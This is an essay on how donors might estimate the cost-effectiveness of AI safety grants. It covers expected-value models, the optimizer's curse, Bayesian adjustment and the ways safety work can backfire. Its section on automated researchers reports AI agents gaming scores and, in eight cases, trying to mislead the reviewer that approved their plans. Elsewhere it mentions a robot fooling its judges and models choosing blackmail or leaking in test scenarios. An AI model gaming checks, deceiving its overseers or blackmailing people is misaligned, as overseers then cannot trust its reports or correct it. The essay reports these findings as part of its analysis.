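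With the 20% discount, all three professional programmes rank above all four student programmes. The trojan prize leads the undergraduate stipends by only 390 to 340, so a slightly lower discount would reverse their order. At very low discount rates, the stipends rank first overall. The discount has less effect on the order of the student programmes, except for the university group. Because that group includes PhD students who will do research soon, it rises to first place when the discount is very high and falls to joint last when it is very low.

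The relevance weights are just as contentious. CAIS says that estimates of a programme's impact could differ a thousandfold between two plausible views about which topics matter. CAIS adjusted many of the other inputs to fit its staff's beliefs, and it hadn't been able to discuss the Atlas figures with that programme's main organisers.

The largest omission is policy. QARYs exclude the work of politicians, lobbyists and military leaders, so a donor can't use them to compare a student group with a campaign for a new law. CAIS also left out how programmes help or hinder each other. It did not convert QARYs into basis points, because that would have required strong assumptions about how research affects the final outcome. This makes the unit easier to estimate, but two donors who agree on every number in the table may still disagree about whether a QARY is worth $3,000 or nothing.

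I think the models were most useful for finding out what people disagreed about.

 CAIS hoped for this too, and urged anyone with different views to publish a model of their own.

### Guessing the steps of one project

Policy and research can be compared directly in microdooms, but the comparison depends on guesses. In the forum discussion *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?*, Thomas Larsen compared a campaign for a law on frontier AI training with a year of research by a trainee.

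For the campaign, Larsen guessed that the law had a 4% chance of passing and would reduce the risk by one percentage point if it did. Multiplying the two numbers gives 0.04 × 0.01 = 0.0004, or 400 microdooms.

The trainee was an average participant in MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. Larsen began with the whole field, which was about ten years old and might have averaged 100 people. That makes 1,000 person-years, which seemed low, so he raised it to 3,000. He then supposed that all this work had solved 1% of the technical problem of alignment, and that solving the problem completely would be half of what humanity needs to avoid catastrophe:

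0.5 × 0.01 ÷ 3,000 ≈ 0.0000017

Larsen gave this as 1.6 microdooms, though it rounds to 1.7. The campaign therefore looks about 240 times as valuable as the trainee's year. Neither estimate includes a cost. If a trainee's year costs $100,000, the campaign is the better buy as long as it costs less than about $24 million.

Larsen called both "terrible estimates that get so many things wrong". Most of the value of the trainee's year probably comes from learning to do better research later, or from drawing other people into the field. The campaign might make later legislation harder to pass. Or the law might create a licensing body that industry soon controls, which could raise the risk by five points instead of lowering it by one. A one-in-six chance of that would cancel the expected benefit.

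He still thought such estimates were better than nothing, and that ten hours of work on each could narrow the uncertainty considerably. Another participant agreed that they were better than nothing but doubted that ten hours would help that much. It wasn't clear, for instance, what "50% of what is necessary" meant, since solving half the problem might remove half the risk or almost none of it. This critic thought a final number would mislead donors who didn't know the field well, and preferred that charities publish their own rough calculations so that donors could inspect the assumptions.

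Larsen's figures also make 29,000 QARYs per $1 million hard to take literally. The $5,200 social event came to 150 QARYs, a twentieth of his total for the entire field's first decade, although the units differ because CAIS weights researchers and topics so differently.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

Hazem Hassan, a first-year university student choosing a career, published a more detailed model in April 2026. He wanted a sceptical estimate that might persuade people who weren't already worried about AI. The main inputs were:

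- a 0.75% risk of catastrophe from AI
- a 5% relative cut in that risk for each doubling of all the safety research ever done
- about 15,000 researcher-years of work by the field, to which the new graduate adds 1.7 before advanced AI arrives
- a 30% allowance for counterfactual impact, since someone else might have done the job
- about 90 billion lives at stake, including future generations

Multiplying these gives about 0.02 microdooms for the whole career, less than 1/2,000 of the 49 in the 2023 logarithmic model. That comes to about 1,650 lives. At $4,000 to $5,400 per life, a donor would have to give GiveWell's charities $6.6 million to $8.9 million to save that many. Hazem's spreadsheet, which has more steps, gives $13.6 million, or $5.1 million for each year of work. Counting only the eight billion people alive today would cut the yearly figure to less than $500,000.

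The higher price of $5,400 reflects Hazem's unusual decision to reduce the value of a GiveWell donation by about a quarter, mainly because advanced AI might soon end malaria and poverty anyway. In that case, a child saved today would have been safe within a few years.

In May a member of Samotsvety, the forecasting group that Hazem had cited for the 0.75%, pointed out that the group's published estimate was 25%. Hazem had used an AI model to find sources and probably hadn't checked the number. The result is proportional to the risk, so the correction alone would raise it 33-fold, to about $170 million a year. Hazem left the article unchanged and now endorses it only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. The 5% per doubling is still the weaker input, because it came from a forum comment and Hazem said nobody had measured it. Readers also objected that the model left out the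 chance that safety research does harm.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) found that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of the scenarios he modelled, even when he gave no weight to future generations. The answer depends on how effective the spending is, which is unknown. Hazem's model also depends on this, and Hazem took a value for it from a forum comment.

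*Introducing Impact List* describes a website that ranks 73 wealthy philanthropists by the good their donations are expected to do. The site divides donations into 28 cause areas and gives each a cost per life saved, which users can change. One reader estimated its cost for AI safety at $1.2 million per microdoom, or $120 million per basis point, which is near the bottom of Zhang's range.

Models of particular AI safety projects remain rare. Manifund, a platform for funding such projects, has published one on AI safety YouTubers. In April 2026 Austin, who co-wrote that model, said in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* that Manifund had no others on the way.

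### When AI does some of the research

All the workforce models measure research in human working time, but computing power can now replace some of that time. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten known faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief).

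Five agents worked on each fault in parallel. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote the code and trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. A separate program scored the result on several public tests, and the agents shared their findings before trying again, for up to 48 hours. Separately, 28 researchers with relevant publications had up to eight hours each to devise a method. They proposed ideas for seven of the faults, and the best automated method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score on deception, compared with 20% for the humans.

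The contest was uneven because the humans couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) put an agent's cost in an earlier experiment at $22 an hour, including model training. At 2,000 hours a year, $1 million buys about 3 years of human research, 23 years of automated research at $22 an hour, or 125 years at $4.

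A donor who put these prices directly into Hazem's model would get an implausibly good result. At $4 an hour, the 15,000 researcher-years needed to double all the safety research ever done would cost $120 million. If a doubling removes 5% of a 10% risk, the donation would reduce the risk by 50 basis points at $2.4 million each, less than half the price Sempere thought funders should be eager to pay.

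Research hours are not all interchangeable. Chen and colleagues chose faults that a program can score, and they warn that their results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to judge. If a project needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions, and agents can do half of it at $4 an hour, the average cost falls from $150 an hour to $77, or about half. If agents can do 90% of the work, the cost falls to about an eighth. A model of research funding must now include an estimate of the share of work that agents can do, which will differ greatly between projects.

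Good results in an experiment may not carry over to other settings either. In the earlier experiment, nine agents looked for ways to train a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher. They recovered 97% of the possible improvement, compared with 23% for two human researchers, but their best method made no statistically significant difference when Anthropic tried it on one of its production models. By August the results were better. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised that version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model.

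Some automated research may also do more harm than good. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis and colleagues warn that it could look convincing while containing serious errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving developers wrongly confident that a system is safe. Chen and colleagues detected cheating by agents in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its plans. A fixed weight for an "AI research hour" would not account for this, because the hour's value depends on how well somebody checks the work.

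Cheap automated research could make human researchers either less or more valuable. If agents do the same work as people, they count as extra staff, and in the logarithmic model, agents equivalent to 3,150 researchers would lower the value of the 351st person from 49 microdooms to 5. If people instead do work that agents can't, each person becomes more valuable as the number of agents grows. Wen, Qiu and colleagues wrote in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment had far more promising directions than researchers to pursue them. Anthropic expects that the main shortage could move from ideas to evaluation, which means running experiments sound enough for people to trust the results.

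Chen and colleagues found some support for both possibilities. Giving the agents a human researcher's idea to start from didn't improve their results, which suggests that human ideas add little on problems like these. But when the agents worked towards a single test, their methods failed to generalise, so the agents depended on people having built several good tests. CAIS gives equal weight to a scientist who proposes training methods and one who builds tests if their ability and topic are equally good. A donor today would have reason to prefer the one who builds tests.

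## How uncertainties multiply and how estimates are corrected

People who model AI safety multiply guesses, and so does GiveWell, whose figure for malaria deaths is especially rough. But malaria certainly exists, and trials have shown that nets prevent it. An evaluator of AI safety has to guess at several things that GiveWell can take for granted:

- **How large the risk is.** Malaria deaths are badly recorded, but they happen every year. An AI catastrophe has never happened.
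- **When the danger comes.** Research that takes ten years to pay off is worth little if the systems that matter arrive in three.
- **Whether the problem can be solved.** It may be so hard that no affordable amount of research would help, or so easy that companies will solve it without donors.
- **Whether the work applies to the systems that matter.** A method that works on today's models may fail on more capable ones, or on ones built differently.
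- **Whether anyone uses it.** A company has to adopt the technique, or a legislature has to pass the law, perhaps at some cost in money or speed.

On top of these come the chance that the work does harm and the difficulty that nobody can observe a catastrophe that didn't happen.

### How far apart the estimates of risk are

In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5%, and the mean was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very large numbers, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, put the chance of an outcome that bad at 10% or more.

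Well-known individuals often give higher estimates. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes 20% from Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei was estimating the chance of anything going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation, which is broader than extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists such differences of definition among the reasons individual estimates range from effectively zero to near certainty.

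The answer also depends on who is asked. The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5% before the event, while the forecasters Hazem cited gave 0.38% for extinction by 2100. The first figure is more than a hundred times the second, and most of the models in the last section produce results proportional to this probability or a closely related quantity.

Language models' estimates vary much less. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the survey's question. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. But the models were trained on much of the same text, which probably includes the published human estimates, so a donor shouldn't count their answers as 241 independent opinions.

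Timing is nearly as uncertain. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) collects forecasts of when AI will do every economically valuable task better than people, ranging from 2027 to 2047. Someone who starts a five-year PhD in 2027 would finish after the earliest date but have 15 years to do research before the latest.

The guesses are also not independent. People who put the risk at 90% often think the problem is close to unsolvable, while people who expect safety research to work tend to see less risk. Multiplying the first group's risk estimate by the second group's estimate of how much research helps gives a high figure that neither group believes.

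### Multiplying four guesses

Suppose an estimate is the product of four factors, and the evaluator is 90% sure that each factor's true value lies between a tenth of the best guess and ten times it. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve, is a common model for each factor. The best guess is then the median, so the true value is as likely to be above it as below.

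If the four errors are independent, the 90% range of the product runs from a hundredth of its median to a hundred times its median. This is narrower than the range from a ten-thousandth to ten thousand times the median, because four independent guesses are rarely all far too low or all far too high. In powers of ten, the range grows with the square root of the number of factors, from ±1 for one factor to ±2 for four.

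The mean behaves differently. An error of ten times too low adds much more to an average than an error of ten times too high takes away, so each factor has a mean of about 2.66 times its median. For the product:

2.66 × 2.66 × 2.66 × 2.66 ≈ 50

The expected value is the mean. If the four best guesses multiply to one microdoom, the expected value is about 50 microdooms, although the true value is as likely to be below one microdoom as above it.

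Most of those 50 come from rare cases. The product exceeds its mean only about 8% of the time. The best 1% of cases supply about two thirds of the mean, and the worse half supply less than 1%. So the estimate depends mainly on the far end of a distribution that somebody drew by intuition, and people have poor intuitions about the difference between a one-in-a-hundred and a one-in-a-thousand case.

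Small changes in the assumptions therefore have large effects. If the evaluator narrows each range to between a fifth and five times the best guess, the mean falls from 50 times the original median to 7 times it. If the four factors are probabilities with a best guess of 10% each, capping them at 100% lowers the mean to about 19 times the original median. Correlated errors raise the mean. An evaluator who is too hopeful about AI safety in general will probably be too hopeful about all four factors, so the range of the product will be wider than ±2.

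People can keep adding steps and ranges to such a model indefinitely. Sempere warned in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* that those who add enough of them may stop trusting their own estimates.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose three charities achieve nothing, and an evaluator estimates each one's impact with a random error that has a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, but the highest of the three will average 0.85. With thirty such charities, the highest estimate will average about 2. Donors who fund the top-ranked charity will therefore, on average, achieve less than the estimate led them to expect. Smith and Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper in *Management Science*.

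The curse also favours options that people know little about, because larger errors produce more extreme estimates. *The best cause will disappoint you*, by the blogger titotal, simulates a choice between 15 "grounded" and 15 "speculative" interventions. The two kinds were equally good on average, and the true effects of each had a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per $1 million. The estimates had errors of about 50 lives for the grounded interventions and about 200 for the speculative ones.

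A speculative intervention ranked first in 93% of runs, and it was usually the wrong choice. On average, the best-looking speculative intervention appears to save about 390 lives but actually saves about 80, while the best-looking grounded one appears to save about 195 and actually saves about 155. These averages follow from how the simulation was set up.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to multiply each estimate by a weight that depends on how much the true effects vary compared with the errors:

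weight = (spread of true effects)² ÷ [(spread of true effects)² + (spread of errors)²]

This gives 0.8 for the grounded interventions and 0.2 for the speculative ones, so a speculative estimate has to be four times as high to count equally. With the correction, titotal's simulated donor chose a grounded intervention 90% of the time and made the right choice 75% of the time. In the model, a donor who could fund only speculative interventions would benefit from spending up to half the money on research if that cut the errors from 200 lives to 50.

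In real life nobody sees the true effects, so nobody knows either spread. Errors that several estimates share distort a ranking less, and extra scrutiny of the top candidates will already have corrected some of the overestimates. For such reasons GiveWell makes no explicit correction for the curse, though it does multiply the measured benefit of deworming by 0.13 because the evidence comes almost entirely from follow-ups to one experiment. titotal wasn't fully convinced that this is enough, but found barely any discussion of the problem by other effective altruist groups, whose evidence is mostly weaker. Ranking projects by gut feeling doesn't avoid the curse either, because gut feelings can also be wrong.

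titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, extended the argument to rankings of existential risks. A critic replied that the model left out any process of updating on evidence, so at most it showed that people overestimate threats that nobody has researched. That seems a fair limit on the argument about the risk itself. The AI researchers who gave a median of 5% didn't pick AI off a list of possible catastrophes. But a funder who reads a thousand applications and backs the most impressive ones is in exactly the position that Smith and Winkler described.

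### Karnofsky's adjustment

Karnofsky had applied a similar correction to charity in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He began by comparing a restaurant whose three reviews average 5 stars with one whose 200 reviews average 4.75. Nearly everyone would trust the second more, but a diner who took the averages literally would choose the first. A beer-rating site solved the same problem by adding ten imaginary reviews of 3.66, its overall average, to each beer. With the same adjustment, the first restaurant would score 3.97 and the second 4.70.

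The imaginary reviews are a simple form of prior, which is what someone believes before seeing new evidence. For charities, Karnofsky proposed a prior about how much good donations generally do. If the prior and the estimate's error both follow bell curves, the best combined answer is an average of the prior and the estimate, each weighted by one over the square of its uncertainty. Long before he founded Anthropic, Amodei worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky.

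The method is easiest to follow in powers of ten, where 0 means as good as a typical charity, 1 means ten times as good, and 3 means 1,000 times as good. Take a prior of 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so that most charities are within about a factor of three of typical. Then somebody estimates that a project is 1,000 times as good, with an error of 1.5:

(0 ÷ 0.5² + 3 ÷ 1.5²) ÷ (1 ÷ 0.5² + 1 ÷ 1.5²) = 0.3

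Since 10 to the power of 0.3 is about 2, the project now looks twice as good as a typical charity. If better evidence reduced the error to 0.5, the same estimate would shrink only to 1.5, and the project would look about 32 times as good as a typical charity, 16 times better than with the larger error.

Karnofsky thought that donors who try to be cautious usually don't discount nearly enough. In the first case, a donor who cuts the estimate tenfold still believes the project is 100 times as good as a typical charity, but according to the calculation, the estimate should be cut 500-fold.

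Karnofsky didn't want people to run this formula on every grant, because they would have to put numbers on a prior that is mostly a feeling. It isn't even clear which charities the prior should describe. He asked whether the prior for a deworming charity should cover other deworming charities, all health charities, or all charities.

The choice of where to centre the prior can decide the result. At Zhang's lower price of $100 million per basis point, AI safety looks about 30 times as good as nets. With an error of 1.5 orders of magnitude and a prior of ±0.5 centred on nets, that falls to 1.4 times as good. If the prior is instead centred on a typical charity, assumed to be a hundredth as good as nets, the same estimate with the same error makes AI safety about 45 times worse than nets.

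### Replies to the adjustment

In a comment on the 2011 essay, Toby Ord agreed with adjusting estimates and said he already did so informally. He objected that the values of charitable projects don't always follow a bell curve, even on a logarithmic scale. The essay *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* develops this objection at length. In one of Karnofsky's illustrations, an estimate lies ten standard deviations above the prior's mean. A bell curve makes such a value about 10²² times less likely than an average one, which amounts to ruling it out before seeing any evidence.

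The essay also quotes the "charity doomsday argument", a joke by Carl Shulman, another writer on existential risk, that mocks the bell-curve prior. If humanity has a decent chance of building a lasting civilisation, then some efforts to protect it, such as tracking asteroids, must be immensely cost-effective. Under that prior, no charity is immensely cost-effective, so humanity must be doomed.

Priors with fatter tails, in which extreme values are less rare, shrink a well-supported estimate less. If the bell curve in the worked example is replaced with a two-sided exponential with the same standard deviation, the estimate of 3 with an error of 0.5 shrinks to 2.3 instead of 1.5, which makes the project 200 times as good as a typical charity instead of 32. When the error is 1.5, however, the estimate still falls to about 0.3. A fat tail therefore helps projects with good evidence much more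 than projects with poor evidence, and the evidence for AI safety projects is mostly poor.

In the essay's example, the number of lives charities save follows a power law. Every charity saves at least 10 lives per $1 million, one in 1,000 saves at least 1,000, and one in a million saves at least 100,000. A project said to save 100,000 needs only a 1% chance of doing so to match a proven charity that saves 1,000, so the evidence has to raise that probability from one in a million to one in a hundred. According to the essay, much of this increase comes from simply ruling out charities that nobody would take for extraordinary, which make up most of the million. The essay also notes that people overcome worse odds all the time, such as when they recognise an acquaintance in a foreign country. But seeing someone's face is excellent evidence, far better than any argument about future AI.

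Another reply is that the prior may come from the wrong population. Someone who has seen a million white swans in the northern hemisphere can't conclude that the first southern swan has a one-in-a-million chance of being black. Similarly, a long record of ordinary charities may provide little evidence about work on existential risk. A donor may also count the prior twice. If Zhang was already sceptical when naming a price, adjusting that price again for general scepticism will make the estimate too low.

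Karnofsky answered that he agreed with the essay's title, and that the adjustment ruled out only those existential risk charities that made no strong case for their effect and relied on the size of the stakes. In practice, the dispute is about how strong the case for a particular project has to be.

### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

Karnofsky returned to the subject in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), this time mostly without formulas. Sequence thinking means putting everything into one model, making a best guess at each step and accepting the result. Cluster thinking means considering a decision from several perspectives, working out what each implies, and limiting the influence of any perspective likely to change with more information.

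He compared a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research to improve the odds of eventual space colonisation. A sequence thinker halves the estimate for vaccines because the evidence is weak, then halves it again because of doubts about the organisation. The estimate for space research is cut by 95%, then 75%, 80% and another 95%. Together, these cuts reduce it 8,000-fold, compared with fourfold for the vaccines. Space research still ranks higher if its initial estimate was more than 2,000 times that of the vaccines, which can easily happen when the estimate includes all the people who might live on other planets.

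A cluster thinker gives little weight to the calculation favouring space research because it is so uncertain. They choose the vaccine charity on more reliable grounds: it is a better organisation, it has more expert support, and its type of work has a better record. On this approach, a shaky argument that one cause is 100,000 times as good as another counts for no more than a shaky argument that it is ten times as good.

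Cluster thinking is attractive mainly because it protects against a missing step. The economist Robin Hanson used ten propositions, each of which he thought 50% to 80% likely, to argue for paying to have one's body frozen after death. If one of them really has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being true, or if the argument depends on an eleventh that Hanson didn't think of, the calculation fails. Lowering the final probability a little doesn't fully solve this problem. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* objects that a sequence thinker gives the adjusted probability the same weight whether the reasoning behind it is solid or doubtful.

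Nobody else can check the weights used in cluster thinking, so a funder can use it to dismiss any unwelcome calculation. Jonah Sinick, who had worked at GiveWell, also argued in the comments on the 2011 essay that the best charities may be many powers of ten better than the rest, and that people often can't sense the difference by intuition alone. Karnofsky accepted some of these criticisms. He thought sequence thinking was better for finding new ideas and showing other people one's assumptions, but he preferred cluster thinking for the final decision.

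AI safety probably owes its place in effective altruism to sequence thinking, because a cluster thinker in 2005 would have found few experts and no track record in its favour. The two approaches now differ less on AI safety, because many AI researchers take the risk seriously and expert opinion is no longer so clearly against the cause. But expert opinion about the risk does little to help a donor choose between two research groups.

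### Tiny probabilities of vast payoffs

Both the adjustment and cluster thinking were meant partly to deal with Pascal's mugging, a problem in which a stranger asks for $10 and threatens to use magic powers to harm an enormous number of people if refused. The claim is almost certainly false, but the stranger can always name a number large enough to make paying appear to have the higher expected value.

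In Karnofsky's 2011 model, a larger threat counts for less. If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the stranger claims a value of X with a standard error that is also X, the adjusted value is X ÷ (X² + 1). A claim of 10 is then worth about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 is worth about 0.001. This result depends on the prior. Karnofsky thought the crucial question was whether the probability of doing at least X units of good falls faster than X rises. If it falls more slowly, the largest payoffs dominate again.

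In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews made a similar complaint about AI safety charities. If the future could hold 10⁵⁴ people, a charity needs only a minute chance of saving them to beat every other cause. But the conclusion depends on how small that chance is, and nobody can tell whether it has sixteen zeroes after the decimal point or dozens more. In *Stop Adding Zeroes* (Slate Star Codex, 2015), the blogger Scott Alexander agreed that such arguments were shaky but replied that people worried about AI rarely used them and didn't need them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI safety writer who coined the term "Pascal's mugging", has also told people not to argue this way, partly because evidence can't change a conclusion that holds at any probability.

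Few respondents to the surveys above would call the risk tiny. A 5% chance of losing everyone alive today equals 400 million expected deaths, without counting future people. Growiec and Prettner find that even a low probability of catastrophe would justify substantial safety spending by a planner acting for all of humanity.

However, one donor's effect on the risk is tiny. At Zhang's lower price, a $100,000 grant reduces it by one in ten million. Effective altruists usually answer that this is a small share of a large joint effort. A thousand such grants would reduce the risk by one basis point, but none would be made if every donor declined because their own share was so small.

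This reply is good if the thousand grants would buy a basis point. The small number in the mugger's case reflects doubt about whether his story is true at all, whereas the grant's is supposed to come from dividing up a real effect. But the price per basis point depends on guesses about whether the problem can be solved, whether the research applies and whether anyone will use it. If the whole field's work is irrelevant to the systems that matter, all thousand grants fail together.

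## Whether a donation could increase the risk

Some grants could make a catastrophe more likely, whereas a grant for irrelevant research only wastes money. Sign uncertainty is doubt about whether an action does good or harm, rather than how much. A model that multiplies positive factors can't represent sign uncertainty, because the result is positive however wide the factors' ranges are. Wider ranges can even make a project look better, as in the four-factor example above, where uncertainty raised the expected value to 50 times the median.

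Suppose a $1 million grant has a 10% chance of averting 10 microdooms. The expected benefit is one microdoom, which matches the bottom of Zhang's price range. Now add a 2% chance that the project backfires and adds 50 microdooms:

0.10 × 10 − 0.02 × 50 = 0

The grant's expected benefit is now zero. Few donors could tell a 1% chance of backfiring from a 3% chance, but on average the grant averts half a microdoom at 1% and adds half a microdoom at 3%.

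Hits-based giving can work even when projects' benefits vary widely, but not when the projects share a harmful side effect, because more funding then does more harm.

### How safety work can backfire

Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, describe four ways alignment work could raise the risk. They use "alignment" to mean how far an AI system acts as its developer intended.

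The first problem is that a better-aligned system is usually a better product. Researchers initially developed reinforcement learning from human feedback as a safety technique. People rate a model's answers, and the developer trains it to give the kind they prefer. The technique also made GPT-4 more useful, and revenue from useful models helps pay for more capable ones. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorts 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 39%, was about improving human feedback.

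Safety research can also produce ideas for building stronger models. One team said that interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, made possible its work on models that handle longer texts. Guest and colleagues doubt that such accidents matter much, since many people already try to make AI more capable on purpose. Warnings about powerful AI may also attract people who want to build it. Worries about large-scale risks played some part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

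The harm from speeding up AI depends on what people would do with the extra time. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guessed that a superintelligent AI built immediately would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower this by about one percentage point. A percentage point is 10,000 microdooms, so building the AI a day sooner would add about 27. Larsen valued the trainee's year of research at 1.7 microdooms, so at that rate it would do net harm if it sped up AI by more than an hour and a half.

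One person probably changes the pace by much less than that. If 100,000 people contribute equally to making AI more capable, one more person speeds up progress by about five minutes a year, which adds 0.1 microdooms. If only 10,000 people contribute, one more adds one microdoom.

Delay also carries risk, because a well-aligned superintelligence could protect humanity from other dangers. McAleese put natural risks such as asteroids at only 0.0001 percentage points a year, but Ord's estimates for all existential risks except AI imply roughly 0.07 points a year. Even at that higher rate, delay looks much safer than speed if a year of alignment research achieves as much as McAleese guessed, though speed looks safer if it achieves only a twentieth as much.

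The second problem is a false sense of security. Guest and colleagues describe a robot that learned to fool the people judging it by placing its hand between the camera and an object, so that it seemed to be holding the object. They also suggest that the world may have benefited from Microsoft releasing its Bing chatbot in 2023 without fixing its obvious misbehaviour, because the known fixes might not have worked on more capable systems and the public failure drew attention to the problem without doing much harm. Safety tests can also create false security. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 of them and found that 81% covered only risks that were already defined.

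Guest and colleagues call the third problem the dangerous valley, where a system is safe enough for its developer to release but not safe enough for everyone else. Suppose a company would gain $10 billion from releasing a system and lose $100 billion in a catastrophe. It will release the system if the chance of catastrophe is below 10%. If society would gain $50 billion and lose $50 trillion, it should accept a chance of at most 0.1%. Research that cuts the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 5% then leads the company to release a system it would otherwise have withheld, which raises the actual risk from zero to 5%.

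The last problem is that a developer may have bad intentions. A totalitarian government, for example, would find a well-aligned system more useful for surveillance than an unreliable one.

Guest and colleagues think funders can reduce all four problems enough to make support for alignment very beneficial overall. They don't estimate how large the problems are, so their list suggests questions to ask about a grant but isn't evidence that grants do harm on average.

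### How far safety tests measure capability

In *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024), researchers at CAIS tried to measure part of the overlap between safety and capability. They combined each language model's results on 12 ordinary benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics and medicine, into one capability score. The score was the first principal component, the weighted combination that accounts for the most variation between models, and it captured about 71% of the variation among 26 chat models. The researchers then checked whether models with higher capability scores also ranked higher on safety tests.

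In this table, 100% would mean the two rankings are identical, and a negative number means more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 79% |
| GPQA | Answers hard science questions | 78% |
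| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists tricks to obtain harmful answers | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's view | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests largely measured general capability. A company could train a larger model, score higher on those tests and advertise the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues called this safetywashing, and warned that researchers applying for grants have a similar incentive to describe capability work as safety work.

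These correlations compare different models and don't measure what one project changes, so they don't show that work on truthfulness does harm. A high correlation mainly suggests that a project will have little counterfactual impact, because the problem will probably shrink anyway as models improve. The negative correlations are more worrying for a donor whose grant might speed up AI, since those problems get worse as models improve.

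The 2024 models are now old, and later studies have found more mixed results. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety tests for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One test asks a model to judge whether records of an agent's behaviour are safe. The correlation with general knowledge was 0.71 when scores counted accuracy on safe and unsafe records equally, but 0.16 when they counted only the safe records. That second correlation had been 0.85 among the first nine models tested. More knowledgeable models were also somewhat more likely to choose blackmail or leaking information in fictional scenarios.

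A grantmaker shouldn't rely on one correlation from a few models. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures by AI agents, gives some reason for hope. It finds only a partial link between gains in capability and gains in safety, and reports that safety training reduced agents' vulnerabilities by much more than general improvement would predict.

### Staff for AI companies, and laws that go wrong

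Donors who pay to train safety researchers may also be training staff for AI companies, where some graduates do safety work and others make the models more capable. By the rough figures above, a year of safety research averts 1.7 microdooms and a year of capability work adds 0.1 to 1. A training programme would then do net harm if it produced more than about 2 to 17 capability researchers for each safety researcher. In a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant described others as willing to accept a ratio of five to one, but nobody in the debate knew the real ratio. Some argued that capability work is good practice for later safety work, but a critic asked how many people ever make the move to safety.

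Safety researchers may also do less good if too many of them join the same company. Carlsmith, who moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic in 2025, lists groupthink and a reluctance to criticise Anthropic among the dangers of concentrating so much of the field's talent there. Carlsmith also worries that the public will take each new recruit as an endorsement of the company.

Advocacy can backfire through the laws it produces or the opposition it provokes. A badly written law could require safety procedures that don't work and take researchers' time away from finding better ones. It could also push companies to make their models give socially acceptable answers rather than true ones, which would make faults harder to find. In August 2025, backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a political group with more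 than $100 million to oppose strict AI rules. Companies often resist regulation anyway, so it is unclear how much of that money was a response to safety campaigns. But an evaluator who estimates only the chance that a law passes will miss the harm from opposition that the campaign provokes.

### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit. OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied by proposing a partnership in which Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other board member, oversee its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy received no shares.

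Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) bases the case for the grant on the partnership rather than the money. If AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. A seat on its board would help Open Philanthropy encourage alignment research, learn about the field and meet leading researchers. The seat would also be useful in many possible futures, whereas a particular line of research might turn out to be irrelevant. Open Philanthropy had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI as widely as possible, but no longer knew of any clear disagreement.

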